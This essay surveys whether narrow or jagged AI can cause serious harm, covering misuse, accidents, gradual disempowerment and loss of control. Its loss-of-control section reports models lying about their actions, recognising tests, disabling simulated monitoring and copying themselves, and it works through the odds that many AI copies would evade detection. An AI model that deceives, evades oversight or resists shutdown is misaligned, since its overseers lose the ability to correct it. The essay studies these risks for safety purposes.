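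The arrangement of the tasks AI can do matters as well as their number. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI is more likely to do a step in a process if it can also do the neighboring steps. If the steps it can do are scattered, people have to keep taking the work back.

Another disadvantage of jagged systems is that users may not know where the gaps are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* illustrates this with a bridge that has one span of 2 meters and one of 8. Long spans are dangerous because they sag. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the way on the long one, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 meters. In the same way, a user with a random task is more likely to land in a large gap in a model's knowledge than in a small one.

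Doubling the number of supports would cut the bridge's spans to 1 and 4 meters. Every part of the bridge would be safer, but a walker would still spend 80% of the crossing on the 4-meter spans. A user who knows where an AI system fails can use it only for the tasks it handles well, just as a walker who can see the supports can keep to the safe parts. This knowledge can be as valuable as a better system, but employers can't get it from a benchmark average. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows that a system does worse at work than on the benchmark when an organization's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. Gans wants developers to publish separate results for each type of task.

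### How quickly people and organizations change

Some bottlenecks lie outside the tasks themselves. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI would transform society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Each has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods does not produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

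In November 2026, after a year and a half of rapid progress, Kapoor and Narayanan restated this view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that how fast society changes will depend more on human and organizational change than on those abilities.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Suppose it takes four years to discover a drug and eight to test it on patients. AI that discovered drugs instantly would shorten the process only from twelve years to eight. People can also change the testing bottleneck, so Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the tests and whether regulators could work differently.

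This is a good reason to doubt that a superhuman drug designer would quickly cure most diseases, but it is not a reason to think that generality would help much, since a machine with every human ability would also have to wait to see whether patients got better. The argument is about speed, so it doesn't limit what AI could eventually change. It also applies best when an effect depends on the cooperation of many people, as when hospitals have to choose to use a new drug. It applies less well to cyberattacks, which don't need the victims' consent.

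### When one ability is enough

The economist Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link is enough to break a chain. His example is an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which someone could use to hack the financial system. The minimum rule applies to the defenders of a computer network, since the network is only as safe as its weakest part, while the maximum rule applies to the attacker, who needs only one method to work.

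Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists abilities that could be decisive in this way. Bostrom calls them cognitive superpowers, and a system has one if it greatly exceeds people in that area.

| Superpower | What it involves | What it could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI systems, including itself | Greater intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning and forecasting | Success at distant goals, even against clever opponents |
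| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers and political support |
| Hacking | Finding and using flaws in computer systems | Computing power, money and control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing new technologies | Weapons, surveillance and other tools |
| Economic productivity | Doing valuable intellectual work | Money to buy influence and equipment |

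A system with one superpower might use it to get the others. A system with the first of the six could redesign itself to be better at the other five. One that was good only at strategy might get human programmers to choose it as the system to improve. One skilled at hacking could steal money to pay for research.

Most of these routes require more than one ability. The hacking system also needs some knowledge of what money is useful for and how to hire researchers without attracting attention. The forum post *Another type of intelligence explosion* concludes that a dangerous AI might have one enormous strength and only a little general ability. It distinguishes between an AI that suddenly becomes much better at what it already does and a narrow superhuman AI that suddenly becomes passable at other things. The second change might not alarm anyone, since the AI would still be worse than an average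 person at everything outside its specialty.

In the replies, one reader objected that a program that can translate a thousand languages will not learn to build nuclear weapons in order to translate more pages. That is probably right, because a translation program has no plans. But a person using the program can supply the plans and most of the general knowledge it lacks. A narrow system with a superpower would therefore give power to the people who control it, even if the system itself never tried to gain anything.

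### Cryptography in 2026

In cryptography, a single ability can be decisive. A cipher or digital signature protects its users only as long as nobody finds a fast way to break it. An attacker who finds one doesn't need to be good at unrelated tasks, such as running a company or doing household chores.

In July 2026 Anthropic described one such discovery in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Working with one researcher, the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would remain secure against quantum computers. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. The model's work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. Each bit of key strength doubles the work an attacker has to do, so cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion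 billion times easier.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had yet used it to protect anything, so the discovery did no damage.

The December 5 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies told the US government before making the announcement and have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers are not affected. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms in current use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which protects much of online finance.

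General-purpose models made all of these discoveries, so the discoveries show that superhuman ability in one field can matter a great deal, but not that a narrow system could reach that level. Finding the flaw in HAWK may have required combining mathematics, programming and an understanding of earlier research. Nobody has published a comparable attack by a program trained only on cryptography.

The cases also show that bottlenecks affect both sides of a contest. An attacker who knows a mathematical weakness still has to obtain the protected data and enough computing power to exploit the weakness. Slow organizations are a problem for defenders, who have to replace vulnerable software everywhere, while an attacker needs to find only one place where it remains. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem before almost anyone else, plan to complete their switch to the newer standards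 in the first half of 2027.

### AI research as a single ability

Intelligence amplification has the oldest argument behind it of any of Bostrom's superpowers. I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at all intellectual work, but his 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion uses only its skill at designing machines. The argument doesn't depend on whether the machine or its successors have unrelated abilities, such as writing poetry.

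Even then, an explosion would not be certain. Jones and Tonetti use a simple equation to explain when growth explodes, and it can also describe AI research:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = g\,X^{\Phi}$$

- $X$ is the level of the technology, which starts at 1.
- $dX/dt$ is how fast that level is rising.
- $g$ is the growth rate at the start.
- $\Phi$ measures how much progress helps or hinders further progress.

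Suppose the technology initially grows at 100% a year. If $\Phi$ is 0.5, the difficulty of finding good ideas increases faster than the machines improve, and the technology is four times as good after two years. If $\Phi$ is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and the technology is 7.4 times as good by then. If $\Phi$ is 1.5, each advance makes the next one come faster, and the solution to the equation reaches infinity after exactly two years. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in real, finite systems usually slows down long before that.

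Software research is also only one source of progress in AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a given amount of money buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms reduce the computing power required by a factor of about three. Together, these multiply AI's effective computing power by about eleven each year. If a superhuman researcher raised the yearly factor for algorithms from three to nine, the total would be about 34. The researcher could not directly make investors richer or factories build faster, although it might design better chips.

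### What the tests of AI research show

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of progress toward automated research, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The most advanced models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 27-hour horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, to almost seven working weeks.

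The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the variation in people's speed would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

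Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can usually check the results. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted the coding and optimization tasks. Models were much weaker at research that depends on judgment. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When Kapoor and colleagues asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

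AI is nonetheless speeding up research at the companies that build it. METR examined one of them in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

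A doubling could be followed by further growth or by none. In the harmonic mean example, output doubles and then stops growing when AI does half of the work without limit and people do the rest as before. If people at Anthropic still choose which questions to study, their judgment could become that kind of bottleneck. METR has not found one so far, which is evidence against an imminent limit, but a bottleneck may become visible only when the other tasks take almost no effort.

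All of this evidence comes from general-purpose models. Nobody has built a system that is excellent at AI research and poor at everything else. Such a system may not count as narrow, because AI research includes tasks as varied as writing code, designing experiments, reading other people's work and deciding which results to believe.

### Could a machine researcher build AGI?

A machine that was superhuman only at AI research would seriously challenge the view that AGI is impractical, because it might find methods that people have missed. Defenders of that view would have to argue that machines will never become that good at AI research, or that something else, such as a shortage of data, would hold them back.

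A machine that was brilliant at AI research would not be a problem for Landgrebe and Smith's view that no machine could ever have general intelligence. If they are right, it could not build a general intelligence either, just as a brilliant mathematician cannot find the largest prime number. It could still build one specialist model after another. If it did so on request for any task that people can do, the result would closely resemble Eric Drexler's collection of AI services, and the dispute would again be about whether to call a collection general.

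Even a superhuman AI researcher would have to wait for slow feedback. To train an AI to be a good doctor or diplomat, it might need years to find out how patients fared or whether a treaty lasted. Its first successes would therefore probably be in areas where AI is already strong, and they could make AI much more powerful while many of its weaknesses remained.

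## What harm could AI do without being general?

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* expresses the common view that only AGI could cause loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. On this view, biological attacks, cyberattacks and several other serious harms require much less. Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else.

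How much the machine has to be able to do depends on how much people contribute to the harm:

| Kind of harm | What the AI must be able to do | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | One dangerous task | The goal, the plan and the other skills |
| Accident | A task that people rely on | Too much trust, or too few checks |
| Gradual harm | Enough useful tasks for wide adoption | Competition and dependence |
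| Loss of control | Planning, evading oversight and surviving attempts to stop it | Access to computers, money or equipment |

### A drug-design program that proposed toxic molecules

In 2021 the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, how someone might misuse its technology. The company had a specialist model that designed possible medicines and avoided toxic ones. As an exercise, its researchers had the model search for toxic molecules instead.

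In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues reported that in less than six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria. Some were known chemical weapons that had not been in its training data. Many others were new, and the company's software predicted that they would be more toxic. Ekins later presented the result to the US National Academies.

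The model did this without knowledge of war or politics. An account of the conference, *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, called such developments a wake-up call.

But nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that the study showed how easily people could redirect the model but did not establish that its proposals were toxic. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the scenario an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons.

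The 1995 Tokyo subway attack gives this criticism some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent discovered in the 1930s, and killed more than a dozen people. The cult had trained chemists and plenty of money, but its sarin was impure, and its attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody. A list of new molecules would not have solved its production problems.

A simple calculation shows who would benefit from a better design tool. Suppose an attack has four stages, one of which is design, and fails if any stage fails. For both attackers in the table, the tool raises the chance of getting the design right from 10% to 100%.

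| Attacker | Chance of success without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Novice (10% at each other stage) | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Expert team (90% at each other stage) | 7% | 73% |

The tool makes both attackers ten times as likely to succeed, but the novice still almost always fails. The need for other skills is therefore a good reason to doubt that a specialist model alone would let an amateur build a weapon. It is much less reassuring when a government or well-funded group already has those skills.

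### Biological tools and general-purpose models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, assesses specialist and general-purpose models separately. One study it cites found that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Researchers have also used a model trained on biological data to design a substantially modified virus, which infects bacteria, not people. Designs like this often fail, so someone still has to test them in a laboratory.

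General-purpose models help with parts of laboratory work, such as explaining procedures and working out why an experiment failed. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses. On a set of biology questions from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%, and the best models now score far higher. But AISI cautions that knowledge alone falls far short of the help a PhD researcher can give in a laboratory.

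The most direct evidence comes from experiments that compare people using AI with people using only the internet. According to the Safety Report, early experiments found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small and used models now outdated. A later one found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stood in for steps in acquiring a biological weapon. Some experts still think novices would struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices.

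Specialist and general-purpose models may matter more together than either does alone. General-purpose agents can now operate specialist tools, so a user can ask for a design in ordinary language. In the four-stage example, the specialist model would improve the design, while the general-purpose model might raise the novice's chances at the other three stages. If it raised each from 10% to 50%, the overall chance of success for a novice with the design tool would rise from 0.1% to 12.5%. Researchers have hardly studied how large this effect is in practice.

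### Cyberattacks

AI that isn't general could still let less skilled people carry out cyberattacks, or let skilled people carry out more of them. Skilled people can already do enormous damage with software that uses no AI. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate.

General-purpose models already do some of this work. The Safety Report describes an attacker who in 2025 used a model to do 80–90% of the work of breaking into networks and intervened only for critical decisions. When it was published, nobody had reported a real attack carried out entirely by AI.

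AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that from late 2024 to February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability doubled every 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. It completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten.

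The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the results do not show how it would do against a security team trying to stop it. Defenders can also use the same skills to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. In a US government competition meant to improve defenses, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organizers had planted in real software.

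Relying on gaps in these models' abilities for protection would be unwise. In February the Safety Report gave breaking encryption as an example of a task AI could not do, because it required precise numerical reasoning. By July Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on the digital signature system HAWK.

### The flash crash

Accidents require even less ability than misuse, since nobody has to intend the harm. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, largely because simple trading programs reacted to one another.

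According to an investigation by two US regulators, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell about 900 in the next.

Other companies' high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. This raised the trading volume without adding real buyers, and the first program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

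On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, before regaining most of the loss. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The futures market stopped falling after an automatic five-second pause in trading. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day, but economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

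None of these programs was close to general intelligence, and the selling program followed its instructions correctly. A person selling by hand would probably have slowed down when prices collapsed. The same company had once taken more than five hours to make a sale of similar size, using both people and software that took price into account.

### Automated debts and fraud checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme did lasting harm with software that was hardly AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the software to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their income every two weeks, but the tax office often had only a yearly total. The software divided that total by 26, as if everyone earned the same amount every two weeks.

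Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. They earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 two-week periods and nothing in the other 13. The software would calculate A$1,000 for every period, so the person would seem to have hidden A$1,000 every two weeks while unemployed.

The government then expected recipients to prove that they did not owe the money. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 such cases a year; under it, the system started up to 20,000 a week. Even at the same error rate, this would have produced up to 52 times as many wrongful debts. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission later called the scheme "crude and cruel".

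The Dutch tax authority used a specialist machine-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the officials who checked a claim could not see why the model had rated it as risky. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Strict laws and officials' decisions also caused much of the harm, so better software would not have prevented all of it.

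### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest targets. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

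People disagree about how much AI contributed to the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that the Revolutionary Guard compound at the site had probably been on an American target list before the war, and that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems did not share information.

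Bloomberg later described a larger role for AI. According to EconoTimes' summary of its report, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target. Sources told Bloomberg that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

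These accounts are mostly compatible. An outdated record can introduce an error, and a fast system can pass it on before anyone checks it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the underlying problem was the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, whether or not that process used AI.

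Albergotti reports that Maven uses general-purpose models, including Anthropic's Claude, to summarize documents, so it is not a purely narrow system. He argues that AI could have prevented the strike, since even an internet search would have revealed the school. A more general system might therefore reduce such accidents, but only if people use it to check the targets as well as list them.

### Experiments on ranking algorithms

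Some harms might build up over years with no event as visible as a crash or a missile strike. Social media companies use algorithms to choose which posts each person sees first. Many of these algorithms are narrow and mainly predict what a person will click on, like or share. If angry posts attract more attention, such an algorithm could affect politics by ranking them higher, even if it contains no information about politics.

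In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 users with the newest posts from the accounts those users followed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of the political posts among the newest. The users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts.

Showing people angrier posts does not necessarily make them more hostile to one another. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed for more than 20,000 users of each platform. Over three months, those users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in political polarization.

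During the 2024 election, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of about 1,200 people. Ten days of this shifted people's feelings toward the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers compared to about three years of ordinary change in the United States.

The two results are compatible because a chronological feed changes much more than the number of hostile posts. In the 2020 experiment, it reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased political content and posts from untrustworthy sources. Neither experiment could measure what happens when everyone uses the same algorithm for a decade and politicians learn to write for it. The evidence suggests that narrow algorithms can affect political feelings, but it does not show whether they have changed whole societies.

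### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risks from AI. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization. A decisive risk involves a sudden catastrophe, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

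Kasirzadeh gives an example of a collapse in which no single AI system has to be general. In the example, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights reinforce one another. People who no longer trust the news are harder to organize in an emergency, and a poorer country has less money to repair its computer networks. A large attack on power grids then leads to collapse.

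Whether small harms accumulate depends on how quickly societies repair them, which a simple equation can illustrate:

$$D_{t+1} = r\,D_t + h$$

- $D_t$ is the total damage at the end of year $t$, starting from zero.
- $r$ is the share of existing damage that remains a year later.
- $h$ is the new damage each year.

Suppose $h$ is 10 and a society collapses if its total damage exceeds 50. If people repair half of the damage each year, $r$ is 0.5 and the total never rises above 20. If they repair only a tenth, $r$ is 0.9 and the total passes 50 in the seventh year, even though each year adds the same amount of new damage.

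Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is difficult to test because nobody knows the real values, or whether harms as different as fraud and surveillance can be added together. Societies have recovered from depressions and world wars, which suggests that they are often good at repairing damage. AI could make repair harder by weakening the institutions responsible for it, such as courts and the press, but it could also help people repair damage faster.

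### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, competition will push institutions to use it, and people will gradually lose much of their influence.

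People could lose influence over their government without any AI system deceiving anyone or seeking power. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on workers has a reason to keep them educated and healthy, and it loses revenue if they strike. If nearly all its revenue came from companies run by AI, it would have less reason to look after workers and would lose less from strikes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Economic and political changes could also reinforce one another, since companies with few workers could pay for lobbying and media that oppose limits on AI.

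This argument applies to many specialist systems as well as to one machine with human-level general intelligence, provided that the systems together replace people in most important roles, as a patchwork AGI might. If some essential tasks still need people, the people who do them keep some power. In October 2024, for example, about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a 62% pay raise over six years. People whose work was no longer essential would not have this bargaining power.

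Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, doubts that the process would go far if developers could cheaply make each AI system serve its user faithfully. People could then have their own systems warn them about the danger and defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues do not think loyal assistants are enough. Someone with no income or political influence may get excellent advice and still be unable to act on it, and a country that slows down to protect its citizens may fall behind one that does not.

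In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason for doubt. They expect that controlling AI will become a large part of people's work, so automation would change human jobs more than it would eliminate them. Their view depends on companies continuing to pay for human control even when it slows them down. Laws can require this, as they already require pilots in airliners that can mostly fly themselves. But such laws work only while people still have enough influence to pass and enforce them.

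### A thought experiment about a deadly narrow AI

In all these cases, people could in principle still switch the systems off. Loss of control usually refers to something harder to reverse. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) associated this danger with general AI, which might acquire resources in pursuit of almost any goal and copy itself to other computers to avoid shutdown.

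Even narrow systems can find solutions that nobody intended. Krakovna describes an experiment in which a program was supposed to design a circuit that produced a regular signal. Its circuit instead worked as a radio and picked up a signal from nearby computers. The program reached this design without any information about radios, by keeping whichever designs scored well.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, imagined a much more dangerous version of this, partly based on an idea from the philosopher Toby Ord. In his scenario, a superhuman program designs medicines to reduce the number of human deaths 50 years from now. It knows a great deal about biology and disease but nothing about politics or human psychology. Its drugs must pass safety trials that last a few years.

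The program could meet its goal of fewer deaths in year 50 by reducing the population before then. At an annual death rate of 0.8%, 64 million people would die that year in a population of 8 billion, but only 640,000 in a population of 80 million. The program might therefore design a drug that improves health throughout the trial and causes sterility or death years later. It could do this without hating people or understanding that they would object.

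One objection to this example is that nobody sensible would tell a program to minimize total deaths. Medical researchers normally measure mortality as a rate, which is 0.8% in both cases, so the smaller population would not improve the program's score. The objection is a good one, but people do make mistakes when they turn a purpose into a formula, as Robodebt's designers did when they averaged incomes.

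Others argue that a narrow program could not keep the plan secret, because someone could ask what each drug was expected to do and a program with no concept of lying would answer truthfully. But a program with no model of human minds might misinterpret the question. It could also accurately report "fewer deaths in year 50" without anyone realizing why, so the plan could stay hidden without any deception.

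A third objection is that the program is not really narrow, since the example works only if it can predict how its drugs will affect the whole world's population decades ahead. Armstrong gives it data on how diseases spread, so some of the knowledge this requires would be part of its specialty. But today's drug-design models, including the one at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, score molecules and do not plan for their effects on society.

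Delayed harm from a medicine is realistic. From about 1940 to 1971, American doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women, and researchers later discovered that it could cause a rare cancer in the women's daughters. But regulators could stop the use of DES once they knew, and nothing in Armstrong's example would prevent people from stopping the new drug. The program can't hide, respond to an investigation or make more of the drug itself. Armstrong accepts that it would be less threatening than a general system that could plan for countermeasures. His example therefore shows how a narrow system could cause a catastrophic accident, but not that it could keep people from regaining control.

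### Which abilities would loss of control require?

The Safety Report gives three conditions for loss of control: a system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Experts do not agree on exactly which abilities this would take. The table combines several abilities from the Safety Report with Krakovna's point about resources. All the evidence comes from general-purpose models.

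| Ability | What it would make possible | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range planning | Pursuing a goal for weeks or months despite obstacles | Models can complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours |
| Modeling people | Predicting how people will respond, and deceiving or persuading them | Models have made false statements about their own actions in experiments |
| Awareness of its situation | Behaving well only during tests | Leading models often recognize that they are being tested |
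| Evading oversight | Avoiding detection and correction | Some models have disabled simulated monitoring when told to reach a goal "at all costs" |
| Acquiring resources | Getting money, computers or human help | Models have completed simulated attacks on undefended networks |
| Copying itself | Continuing after people shut down one copy | Demonstrated only in certain laboratory settings, as of February |

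Most specialist models have almost none of these abilities. AlphaFold does not make plans, and a program that ranks posts cannot copy itself to another computer. A few narrow systems do plan and model people within their specialty. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI for the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. When another player asked why it had not replied, Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. It may have been just imitating how people chat, but the answer shows that a narrow system can produce a lie. Cicero could only play Diplomacy, so it could not have used its negotiating skill to obtain money or computers.

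A jagged general-purpose model is a more plausible candidate. The abilities in the table cover many subjects but leave out most of what people can do. A system would not need to fold laundry, design an enjoyable literature course or understand a poem to escape human control. It might also pay or persuade people to do what it could not do itself. So loss of control does not necessarily require AGI, if AGI means matching people across all cognitive tasks.

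Gaps would still be a serious problem for such a system, because people would be trying to stop it. A strange error that does little harm in ordinary work could expose it. Suppose it has a 1% chance of being detected each day. Its chance of staying hidden for a year is

$$0.99^{365} \approx 2.6\%$$

An AI might not need to stay hidden for a whole year, however, and there could be many copies of it. If 100 copies made independent attempts, the chance that at least one stayed hidden for a year would be about 92%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because catching the first copy would teach people what to look for in the others. The KataGo experiments also showed that an opponent can find a weakness in a superhuman system and exploit it repeatedly. People could do this only if they had time to study the system and still had the power to act on what they learned.

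Ability is only one of the three conditions. Models disabled the simulated monitoring in experiments that researchers designed to reveal such behavior, so the results do not show how often it would happen in normal use, or that a model would keep pursuing the same goal for months. Opportunity depends on people, who decide whether a system gets a bank account, access to its own software or control of a factory.

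The Safety Report distinguishes these active forms of loss of control from passive ones, in which people come to depend on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer direct it. This can happen without the system deceiving anyone or copying itself. People might keep it running because their hospitals or power grids would fail without it, even if they knew about its mistakes and could still switch it off.

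## Would keeping AI narrow make it safer?

Most specialist models lack nearly all the abilities a system would need to escape human control. Developers could therefore reduce that danger by building only narrow systems, even if AGI is attainable. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason not to copy human intelligence. It argues that AI should make up for human weaknesses, since the world already has plenty of people.

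Four recent proposals would restrict AI by removing different things, and only one would produce systems that are narrow in the strict sense.

### Avoiding a dangerous combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants people to avoid building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence (skill at a task). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) illustrates his idea with three machines. AlphaFold is highly skilled but neither autonomous nor general. A robotic lawn mower is only autonomous. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be both skilled and autonomous, but it could do little except drive, so people would be very unlikely to lose control of it.

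Aguirre uses "tool AI" for systems that people can control because the systems lack at least one of the three properties. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that people would lose surprisingly little by building only tool AI. The world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, and better tools would speed up their work. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer. But people could still build AGI later if someone finds a safe way to do it, and rushing may cause a catastrophe that they can't undo.

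To enforce this, he would make developers of systems with all three properties pay for any harm, even if nobody could prove negligence. Systems that lacked one of the properties would face lighter rules. He would also have governments limit the computing power that goes into a model. Such a limit weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that needs ten times the limit today will fit under it in about two years.

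The three properties are also hard to keep apart. Anyone can make a passive general-purpose model more autonomous by connecting it to software that carries out its suggestions. The leading models of late 2026 work as agents on many subjects, so Aguirre's proposal might require companies to restrict products they already sell.

### Prediction without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose making AI safer by removing its goals rather than its generality. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they argue that loss of control requires intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" could answer questions on any subject, but it would have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

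Scientist AI would generate many theories to explain its data, then average their predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. If two equally weighted theories put a new drug's chance of causing serious harm at 2% and 30%, the system would estimate 16%, where an ordinary model might rely on one theory and be overconfident. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm. Software would block the action if that chance was too high.

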